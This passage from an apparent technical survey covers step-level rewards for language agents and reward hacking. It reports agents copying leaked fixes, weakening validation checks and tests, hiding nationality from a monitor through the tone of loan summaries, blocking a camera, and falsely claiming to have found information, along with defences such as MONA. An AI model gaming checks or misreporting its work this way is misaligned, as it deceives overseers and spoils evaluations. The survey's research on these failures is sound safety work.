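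The difference from CM2 may come from task length or from the algorithm, since CM2 uses GRPO. Wei and colleagues also built a GRPO version that compares several actions at every turn. In a two-turn test, an agent trained this way answered 50.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent for one trained on merged rewards. An agent trained on the answer reward alone stopped using its search tool and answered none correctly. But the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With groups of eight and four turns, each question would need 8³ = 512 attempts.

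Turn-level rewards worked poorly when training treated each turn as a separate example. The agent earned high rewards for its searches but answered only 29.3 per cent of questions correctly on average. As with BEACON, local rewards had to be linked to the final result.

### Rubrics for changes of state

Early in training, an agent may fail nearly every attempt. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter agent; 96.5 per cent failed, and 85.6 per cent of the groups of attempts contained no success. Human annotators and a strong model found a useful signal in 72.2 per cent of the actions in failed attempts, although that figure includes actions that were merely carried out correctly.

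TRCA scores what each action changed. Before training, a language model writes three kinds of rubric item for every type of task. Evidence items cover newly revealed information, execution items cover completed operations, and invalidity items cover actions the environment can't carry out. No judge model runs during training. The reward for a turn is

reward = 0.2 × foundational + 0.8 × breakthrough

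The foundational part of the reward gives credit for every evidence or execution item the action satisfies and subtracts a penalty for invalid actions. The breakthrough part gives credit only for items that no earlier turn has satisfied. An item worth 0.25 therefore adds 0.25 the first time and 0.05 on each repeat, which leaves a small incentive to satisfy it again.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, TRCA succeeded on 92.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 78.4 per cent of WebShop tasks, beating GiGPO by 5.3 and 13.4 points. The closest competitor, at 91.7 and 75.5 per cent, was GraphGPO, which joins a group's attempts into a graph and credits each move by its distance from a successful end. TRCA's 0.3-point lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is well within the spread between seeds. On search questions, TRCA averaged 45.4 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter model, 1.9 points ahead of HCAPO.

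Removing either part of the reward lowered success, and removing the breakthrough part lowered it more. With the breakthrough part alone, ALFWorld success fell from 92.0 to 88.3 per cent.

### Finding milestones in the outcomes

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, add milestones to GraphGPO without writing any in advance. A state that successful attempts visit is a possible milestone, and a state that recurs only in failures is a possible trap. Ignoring a small term for how well connected the state is, a milestone's score is

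score = (success rate of attempts that visit it − group's success rate, if positive) + share of successful attempts that visit it

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. All eight visit a search results page. Four also visit a product page, and three of those four succeed. Both pages score 1 (0 + 1 for the results page and 0.25 + 0.75 for the product page), even though visiting the results page can't predict success, because every attempt does it.

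MileGPO therefore also checks the move into each state. It asks whether the move brought the agent closer to success, and whether attempts that made it did better than those that left the previous state another way. Adding the parts one at a time gave these success rates with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent:

| Method | Unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| With discovered milestones, equally weighted | 89.7 | 73.8 |
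| With milestones weighted by score | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| With local checks as well (MileGPO) | 94.6 | 78.6 |

Discovery alone did slightly worse than no milestones, which supports the concern that it adds noisy credit. The figures are averages of three evaluations of one trained model, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

One of the paper's examples shows how the noise can remain after the weighting. Two attempts to buy a shirt began with different searches, and the failed attempt searched in the wrong price range. The weighted milestones gave more credit to the successful attempt's search, which Qian and colleagues present as a correction. But both searches led to the same $16.99 shirt. The failed attempt then bought it without choosing the requested youth fit and scored 0.9 out of 1, so the mistake probably came after the search.

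### Other routes, lost progress and late progress

A milestone can penalize a valid method that its author didn't foresee. If the office checklist requires the agent to open an approval form, an agent that gets the manager's approval by chat loses the reward. Checking for the recorded approval instead would reward both methods. CM2's checklists have this problem too, because each comes from a single recorded dialogue. MileGPO can include any route that succeeds, but only after the agent has found it.

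An agent can also undo a milestone it has reached. TRCA and CM2 treat an item as permanently satisfied, so overwriting the ledger entry wouldn't reduce the reward already given for it. A trainer could instead reward changes in the number of milestones currently satisfied, which would subtract 0.25 for the overwrite and restore it after a repair. But an agent sometimes has to undo a milestone temporarily. In a Sokoban puzzle with two boxes, it may have to push one off its target to make room for the other. If training counts rewards only one turn ahead, the penalty discourages the right move.

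Some progress measures don't change until the task is complete. In the bug-fixing example, the failing test still fails after turn 2, even though finding the function doubled the agent's chance of success. Wei and colleagues' Sokoban experiment has the same limitation. It rewarded the agent for each box on a target, but every puzzle had only one box, so the agent earned that reward only when it solved the puzzle. Before then, it could earn rewards only for correct formatting, and it received small penalties while the puzzle remained unsolved. MT-PPO still had the highest success rate, but rewards for partial progress can't explain that result. A coding trainer could add an earlier reward for opening the file that contains the bug, but an agent that opened every file in turn would earn it too.

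## How do agents exploit rewards for intermediate steps?

Opening every file to collect a reward meant for finding the bug is a mild case of reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that doesn't accomplish the intended task. The problem gets worse if the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. Suppose a coding agent has 40 turns, earns 0.1 each time it runs a test and earns 1 if it fixes the bug. Fixing the bug takes ten turns, including one test, which leaves 30 turns.

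| What the agent does | Reward from tests | Reward for the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug and stops | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Fixes the bug, then runs tests for 30 turns | 3.1 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Runs tests for all 40 turns | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The agent earns 3 from the 30 spare turns, three times the reward for the fix. The second row also applies only if the fix always works. If the fix works less than 90 per cent of the time, the agent earns more on average by ignoring the bug.

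This problem is much older than language agents. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the starting point and was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

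### Cases from language agents

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to compare two long answers, look up facts with search tools and pick the better answer. A correct choice earns a reward of 1, and using the right tool adds 0.5, but only if the choice is correct. When they removed that condition, the agent searched far too much in both training and testing.

Without the condition, a judge that uses the right tool and then guesses at random earns 1.0 on average, 0.5 for using the tool and 0.5 for the guess. A judge that is always right but never searches earns the same. With the condition, the guesser earns only 0.75. Removing the tool reward altogether caused the opposite problem, which Hu and colleagues call "lazy searching". The agent avoided its tools, answered from memory and became less accurate.

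An agent could also fake the work that an intermediate reward calls for. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) divide a coding agent's work into stages and reward each stage that meets its conditions. Programs check some of the conditions, and a language model judges the rest. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest, the agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. Wang and colleagues warn only that an agent "may learn" to do this, although they describe the broader family of such tricks as commonly observed.

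Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, observed an exploit in training, but rewards for single steps didn't cause it. They trained a research agent with several search tools and rewarded only correct formatting and correct answers. The agent sent 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 per cent to the browser that reads the pages. This might just mean that searching worked well enough. Stronger evidence came when they replaced a tool's results with the single word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. They print one example and say the pattern was consistent.

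One remedy adds two rewards for intermediate steps. For the first, the agent has to state after each tool result whether the result helped and cite the useful parts. A valid statement scores 1 and an invalid one −1, and the agent receives the average over all its steps, so extra steps don't raise the score. For the second, the trainer tests whether the cited evidence matters by replacing it with irrelevant text and measuring how far the agent's confidence that the result helped falls. The reward equals the fall, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7.

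The agent trained this way correctly answered 78.0 per cent of one set of questions that require several documents, compared with 67.4 per cent for the earlier agent with the same tools. So rewards for steps can also reduce hacking, if they are hard to earn without doing the work.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm could have charged their cyclist as much for riding away from the goal as it earned for approaching. Every full circle would then have earned nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general version of this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The trainer chooses a potential, Φ(s), which can be any function of the state, and adds this to the reward for each turn:

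Fₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

This is potential-based shaping. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent goes from state A to B, then to C and back to A. The added rewards are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a loop of any length earns nothing. With discounting, the same cancellation over an attempt of T turns leaves

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

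If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policies are best.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form that depends on the state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in some task. For example, if the added rewards around a loop of states total more than zero, the agent may repeat the loop instead of finishing the task. If they total less than zero, the agent may avoid a detour that the task requires.

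The γ in the formula is easy to forget, but without it an agent can gain a little reward each time it moves back and forth between two states. Suppose the discount is 0.95 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1, then back. If the reward is the plain difference in potential, the agent receives +1 and then −1, for a discounted total of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. With the correct formula, it receives 0.95 and then −1, for a discounted total of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.

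### Where the cancellation breaks down

The guarantee holds only if the trainer sets the potential to zero at the end of each attempt. Let Φ be 0.1 times the number of tests the agent has run so far. The agent's history includes this number, so Φ is a legitimate potential, and without discounting it gives exactly the 0.1 per test of the opening example. Even if the files return to the same state after every test, the history doesn't, so Φ keeps rising. After 40 tests it is 4.0. Setting it to zero on the last turn subtracts 4.0 from the agent's reward, so the tests add nothing overall. If the trainer forgets to do this when an attempt runs out of turns, the agent keeps the 4.0. TRACE's basic credits also add up to the final value minus the initial one, but TRACE doesn't set the final value to zero, so the credits still favour attempts that end where the answer looks likely.

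Taking the potential back also limits how much an agent can learn from shaping. Without discounting, the rewards from turn t to the end add up to the original return minus Φ(sₜ), so a method that credits each turn with all the rewards that follow is only using Φ as a baseline. As with a critic, shaping distinguishes between the turns of a single attempt only when the method credits each turn with rewards from just the next few turns, and then errors in Φ can reinforce bad turns. The theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, so training may still fail to find them.

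A learned potential can change while the agent is working. Suppose a model rates a state at 0.4 when the agent leaves it, and an updated model rates the same state at 0.6 when the agent returns. The agent then earns 0.2 for going in a loop. The trainer can prevent this by scoring the whole attempt with one frozen version of the model. The agent may still be able to fool the frozen model, for example by falsely writing that all the tests pass. It loses the undeserved gain at the end of the attempt, but if the credit for an action mainly counts the rewards soon after it, training may still make the false statement more likely.

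Normalization stops the rewards from adding up to the net change in potential, even when the potential is fixed. Subtracting a group's mean does this, as it did with IGPO's information gains, and so does dividing by different standard deviations. Suppose an office agent spoils a ledger entry and then repairs it, which changes the potential by −0.25 and +0.25. If the standard deviation is 0.5 among the turns compared with the damaging turn and 0.1 among those compared with the repairing turn, the rewards become −0.5 and +2.5, and the agent gains 2 overall. Setting negative rewards to zero has a similar effect, because the agent then receives 0.25 for each repair and no penalty for the damage.

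### Paying once, gating and penalties

Simpler defences change when the agent earns a reward. Rewarding only the first test cuts the total reward for 40 tests from 4.0 to 0.1, but the trainer then has to decide when two events count as the same. If every new test command earns a reward, the agent can change one option each time and collect it again. If only the first test in an attempt earns a reward, the agent gets nothing for retesting after an edit, even though retesting is good practice. The agent also keeps the reward for a milestone it later undoes, as it does with CM2's checklists. A separate approach trains the agent in a way that limits its planning for reward.

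Gating pays for intermediate steps only if the attempt succeeds, as in the judge's original reward. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two large models as agents, does this by multiplication for some coding tasks:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The test result is 0 or 1, so a failed attempt earns nothing, however well the grader rates it. In the opening example, with gating, an agent that ran tests but never fixed the bug would earn 0 instead of 4.0. An agent that fixed the bug and then ran 30 more tests would still earn 4.1. Preventing that requires a cap, which multiplication provides if the scores can't exceed 1. Gating also doesn't help in groups where every attempt fails.

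Wang and colleagues combine a cap with penalties. Success counts as 1 and failure as −1. In a successful attempt, a completed stage adds 0.5 and an incomplete one subtracts 0.5. In a failed attempt, these adjustments shrink to 0.2. Separate programs check for suspicious tool calls, such as the same command several times in a row or a command that does nothing. A flagged call's reward drops to −1 if it was higher. Tool calls never earn a bonus, so the agent can't gain reward by making more of them.

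| | Stage completed | Stage incomplete | Flagged call, completed stage | Flagged call, incomplete stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Failed attempt | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

Wang and colleagues use these rewards only in groups where either no attempts pass or at least 75 per cent do. In other groups, only the outcome determines the reward, so a flagged call in a successful attempt is not penalised.

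The cap is weaker than it looks in groups where every attempt fails. Dividing by the standard deviation undoes the cap, as it does with SWE-TRACE's rubric. If half of the turns at some stage have a reward of −0.8 and half have −1.2, these become +1 and −1 after normalization. A flagged call in an incomplete stage of a failed attempt also incurs no extra penalty, because its reward is already below −1.

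Penalties without bonuses can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and loses 0.1 for each faulty tool call. If it has a 10 per cent chance of success and 5 per cent of its 40 calls are faulty, it expects to gain 0.1 and lose 0.2, so giving up immediately is better. Xiaomi gives a faulty tool call no credit in a successful attempt and extra blame in a failed one. To limit the build-up of penalties, it gives the rest of the text in the batch slightly more credit or less blame.

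### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute this exploitation to adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest-scoring remaining step. Suppose a process reward model scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. The sum is 2.8 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding ten steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum to 11.8 but leaves the minimum at 0.2, so padding a solution with high-scoring steps doesn't raise its value.

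On mathematics problems, training with the sum of the step scores collapsed almost at once. Training with the minimum step score matched the accuracy of training on checked final answers in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Some models still learned to exploit the minimum by giving very short responses, which were scored too highly because fewer steps leave fewer chances for a low score. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking further.

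Using the minimum step score suits mathematics, where one invalid step can ruin a proof. It suits agents less well because they can undo their mistakes. In the bug-fixing example, the bad edit at turn 3 would set the score for the whole attempt, even though the agent reversed it one turn later. After one serious mistake, an agent would also gain nothing from choosing its other steps well, as long as none of them scored lower than the mistake.

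### Paying only for steps that change the result

Counterfactual credit compares the results of taking a step with the results of taking an alternative, as C3 did for messages between agents. Running an unchanged test for the thirtieth time makes no difference to the results, so that step gets zero credit on average.

*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Meng, 2026) applies counterfactual credit in a method called CVT-RL, which deletes steps, substitutes other steps or evidence, or alters tool results, and then continues with a frozen copy of the agent. Measured hacking fell from 7.2 to 3.9 per cent. Human reviewers estimated the rate at 4.6 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for a method that had the same information. When hacking attempts were adapted to evade the detector, CVT-RL's rate rose to 7.1 per cent,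 which nearly cancelled the improvement. CVT-RL also directly restricts unsupported claims, skipped checks and tampering with tools, so counterfactual credit may account for only part of the reduction.

Those figures come from the version of June 2026. A later version, by Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, renames the method PCCC-RL, uses different tasks and saves computation by testing only some of the steps. A predictor first guesses the credit, d, for every step. The trainer then tests each step with a known probability q, by branching with both the agent's action and an alternative. If the observed difference in reward is D, the credit is

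d, if the trainer doesn't test the step

d + (D − d) / q, if it does

Suppose the predictor gives a useless search a credit of 0.10, the trainer tests a quarter of such searches, and the test shows no difference. Three times in four the credit is 0.10, and once in four it is 0.10 − 0.10/0.25 = −0.30. The average is zero, so the agent can't gain credit in the long run by adding useless searches that the predictor overrates. However, the credit is noisier, because a step that the trainer rarely tests gets a very large correction when it is tested. The method also needed about twice as much computation as training on the final reward alone, for the same amount of ordinary training data.

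Counterfactual credit also depends on the final check. If an agent finds a leaked answer and its chance of passing rises from 0.30 to 1, finding the answer gets +0.70 credit. The measurement is correct because the leak did cause the success. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20 per cent of the verifier's labels during training, the share of questions with both a correct answer and complete evidence fell from 36.8 to 30.2 per cent on one dataset, and the method lost nearly all of its lead over a simpler one.

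### Hacking the final reward

Agents can exploit leaked answers even when they are rewarded only for outcomes, not for intermediate steps. Xiaomi trained its models to repair old bugs in public software and rewarded them for passing the tests. The developers had already published fixes, so the agent could look them up. It downloaded the latest version of the plotting library Matplotlib and read the corrected file instead of working out the repair. For a bug in the testing tool pytest, it installed a newer release and read the source.

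Training on test results also encouraged less obvious workarounds. Xiaomi found that without a grader to compare the quality of successful attempts, the agent increasingly hid errors and relaxed validation checks to pass the tests.

Xiaomi removed leftover build files and later versions from the environments and blocked network access to published fixes. A separate agent then searched for remaining leaks, and the cleaning continued until the agent found none. During training, a grader sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before computing the group average. If eight of 16 attempts pass and one of those eight copied its answer, this changes the copied attempt's advantage from +0.50 to −0.44 and raises that of each honest success from +0.50 to +0.56. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent throughout training, but that figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

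How often agents hack outcome rewards depends heavily on their earlier training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models first learned to imitate examples, about 1 per cent of which showed cheating. Reinforcement learning on the outcome then raised their hacking rate to nearly 100 per cent within a few hundred steps. Models without this earlier training didn't reach such rates.

Exploitation also depends on how widely a trick works. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used a faulty verifier that accepted certain wrong answers. It varied how many questions accepted the same wrong answer while keeping the share of wrong answers accepted fixed. Hacking increased as more questions accepted the same wrong answer. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so hacking learned on one question was spreading to others. The study tested only final answers, but the result suggests a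 particular risk for step rewards, because a rule such as "0.1 for running a test" usually applies to every task and the same trick then works on all of them.

None of these rates shows whether agents exploit step rewards more often than final rewards. Xiaomi's 2 per cent counts copied solutions in environments that the company had cleaned and kept auditing. Meng's 7.2 and 3.9 per cent come from other agents, tasks and definitions of hacking. Hu and colleagues' experiment with a judge comes closer to a matched test, because they trained the same model with and without the tool reward. But one version searched too much and the other too little, and they didn't count the two faults on a common scale. A fair comparison would require training the same agent on the same tasks with each kind of reward, using equal computation. The same reviewers would then look for both kinds of exploit without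 knowing which reward the agent had received.

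## Is it safer to stop rewards from reaching earlier steps?

Critics, branching and return decomposition all carry information about the final result back to earlier turns. If the final reward is faulty, they also credit any earlier turn that helped the agent exploit it, such as one where it looked up a leaked answer.

One safety proposal stops later rewards from reaching earlier turns. Each turn's only reward is the one an overseer (a person, a program or another model) gives it at the time, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later reward that the overseer doesn't understand.

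### Judging the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in a post for the research organization Ought, distinguish two ways to train a machine-learning system. Outcome-based training adjusts the whole system until its results score well, while process-based training divides the work into steps that people understand, with supervision at each step. If the system advises a business, outcome-based training reinforces decisions that turned out to be profitable, whereas process-based training reinforces decisions that looked sensible beforehand to a well-informed supervisor.

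Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process-based training partly because some outcomes, such as the result of a thirty-year forecast, come too late to use. They also expect capable systems to game outcome measures, for example by tampering with sensors. But they concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on school mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted wrong answers, and also how often a correct answer came with at least one faulty step:

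| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with a scorer trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with a scorer trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without a scorer, supervising the steps hardly changed the number of wrong answers but seemed to produce sounder reasoning. With a scorer, which also helped choose the final answer, the source of its labels made little difference. The predictions of the scorer trained on final answers matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics. A faulty step rarely leads to the right answer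 in a mathematics problem, but manipulating a user may well raise a satisfaction score.

In the last row, training treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 possible next steps, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there, so later steps had no effect on the choice. Uesato and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback also removes a reason to tamper with rewards, but they didn't test this. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction may learn to steer the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If the user rates each action separately, a later change in preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it.

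However, the argument fails if training adds up the ratings. An action that made the user easier to please would then raise later ratings, and ordinary reinforcement learning would credit that action for the increase.

### What MONA removes from the return

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this reasoning into a training method. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which at least two steps are needed to get the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. At turn t, the two kinds of training try to maximize the average of these quantities:

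ordinary return: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T

MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

The overseer's approval, a number that reflects how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, replaces every term after rₜ. In practice, the trainer splits each attempt into single turns, adds the approval to each turn's reward, and trains on every turn as if it were a complete task.

Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests and later earns a reward when its code passes them. A judge gives thorough and trivial tests the same reward, 0.09, because both kinds are correct. The code then passes 60 per cent of the tests if they are thorough, and all of them if they are trivial.

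| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Ordinary return from writing them | MONA's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by 0.40. MONA removes the incentive to weaken tests, but it gives the agent no reason to make them thorough unless the overseer also rewards coverage.

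Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval that action receives.

### Long plans from short-sighted training

An agent trained this way can still follow a long plan if the overseer looks ahead. In the bug-fixing example, running the failing test at turn 2 repairs nothing, so its immediate reward is zero. An overseer who expects the test to reveal the fault can still give that step an approval of 0.30. The agent then learns to run the test first, even though the training update for that turn uses no later rewards.

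Two theorems show how far this can go. Let V_π be the value of a state when an expert with policy π takes over. If the approval equals the expected value of the next state, then, without discounting,

rₜ + approvalₜ = rₜ + E[V_π(sₜ₊₁)] = Q_π(sₜ, aₜ)

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q_π earns at least as much reward on average as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation. If the expert is optimal, the agent is also optimal.

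In both theorems, success means earning the reward as written. If that reward is flawed, the optimal policy exploits the flaw, and an overseer who forecast the reward perfectly would approve of the exploit. The overseer therefore has to forecast whether an action will lead to what they actually want. In one of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, and a real overseer wouldn't have such a policy.

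### Three environments with a hack built in

Farquhar and colleagues compared agents trained with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed so that hacking would increase reward. Both agents received the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the code. It was prompted to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little to learn. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it chose a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It scored well on its own tests but badly on hidden ones. MONA's agent received less reward in training but did better on the hidden tests.

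In the second environment, the same model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. MONA's agent roughly reached that limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it by hiding nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score.

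A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to be why the agent hid this information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still hid it.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the attempt ends when the camera detects this. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, while MONA's agent pushed in only one. Training with MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it.

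The language-model tasks had only two turns each, so they don't show how well MONA works over dozens of turns. A further experiment with auctions was inconclusive, because ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### Approval that depends on the outcome

In another test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal. Training still used only each turn's immediate reward, but the approval for the summary now depended on the outcome of the later decision.

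This is a form of branching. The same problem affects most dense rewards that trainers estimate from outcomes, including the scores of a process reward model trained to predict success. Setting λ to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because a critic's predictions still reflect the later rewards it was trained on.

Suppose a coding agent changes an obscure setting, and continuations from that point show that its chance of passing the final tests has risen from 0.40 to 0.90. The overseer sees no reason why the change would help.

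| What the change really did | Credit estimated from outcomes | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed a fault that nobody had understood | +0.50 | 0 |
| Made the final tests skip the broken feature | +0.50 | 0 |

Outcome credit reinforces both changes, and independent approval reinforces neither. Outcome credit is the better choice when the final check is more reliable than the overseer's foresight. Independent approval is safer when the agent might corrupt the check, or when a passing result can hide serious harm.

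There are also positions in between. Farquhar and colleagues think the safest overseer would ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful the action looks if the agent continues the task, without observing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the real result and uses it to judge the earlier action has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

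An overseer who relies on forecasts can still reward a hack. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a loan summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it worked.

### What the overseer can't foresee or prevent

The main drawback of independent approval is that the agent can't learn from outcomes that surprise its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move beforehand would probably have disapproved, whereas training on the result of the game could reinforce it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, also lists lower performance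 as a drawback of short-sighted training.

A trainer can recover some performance by crediting each action with rewards from the next M turns and using approval to account for later effects. In the grid environment, this let agents succeed even when the approval was noisy, but the hack returned when M was too large. M could safely be larger when the hack required more boxes to block the camera. In a real task, though, nobody knows in advance how many turns the shortest hack will take.

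An agent can also still hack the reward within a single turn. In the programming task, it can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. If intermediate steps are rewarded, it may also be able to farm those rewards one turn at a time. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough to evaluate, which is difficult when one command can run a long script. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on the same idea, also describes isolating the AI while it thinks, which would limit what it can do before anyone reviews its proposal.

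The agent can also exploit the approval, for instance by writing a persuasive explanation for a bad action. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, short-sighted training greatly reduces the scope for such failures, but a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval this way.

MONA removes an incentive to plan hacks but not the ability to plan them. A model may acquire long-term goals from other parts of its training and pursue them across turns. An action that looks good on its own merits may happen to set up a hack that the model later finds.

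### Evidence from 2026

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. That advice needs re-examining now that agents attempt longer hacks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested coding agents on very long software tasks and found attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks it audited. Several exploits took more than 30 steps. The checks prevented all of them from earning a reward, but the trials can't show whether training on distant rewards caused the behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. It found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases reward hacking.

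Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid environment. Using the original experiment's published data, without repeating the training, Heath confirmed that the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of attempts and MONA's agent in none. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one, which subtracts the predicted chance of hacking from the predicted chance of intended behaviour:

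| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval produced no hacking, but the agent rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so, as Heath acknowledges, it may not have learned enough to hack. The learned overseer also needed examples of hacking to train on, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognize.

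## Do denser rewards produce better agents?

Most trainers who reward intermediate steps want more capable agents, not just safer ones. Few studies test whether denser rewards help by changing only the density and keeping the model, tasks, algorithm and amount of computation the same. "Denser" can also mean different things. For a coding agent, it might mean a final score that counts the tests passed, a reward at every milestone, or the usual pass-or-fail result divided more finely among the turns. Evidence for one of these may not apply to the others.

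### Four rewards for planning a trip

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, varied the detail in the final score. They used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which the agent looks up transport and accommodation with six tools and then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against commonsense rules, such as not inventing facts, and hard constraints, such as the budget. The four rewards were:

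- **Sum:** the fraction of checks passed in each category, plus a point for each category passed in full and a point for overall success
- **Macro:** only the points, without the fractions
- **Success:** 1 if the itinerary passes every check and 0 otherwise
- **Curriculum:** Sum early in training, changing to Success later

Suppose an itinerary meets all the hard constraints but passes only six of eight commonsense checks. Sum gives it 2.75 out of 5, Macro gives it 1 out of 3, and Success gives it 0. Each of the four rewards arrives once, at the end, and GRPO applies it equally to the whole attempt, so the experiment doesn't test rewards for single turns.

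Agents of the same size started from the same Qwen2.5 checkpoint, which had already been trained to imitate successful attempts, and then trained on the same 1,000 travel requests. The table shows their success on 1,000 new requests and their average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets that they hadn't trained on, where their only tool was a Wikipedia search.

| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
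|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
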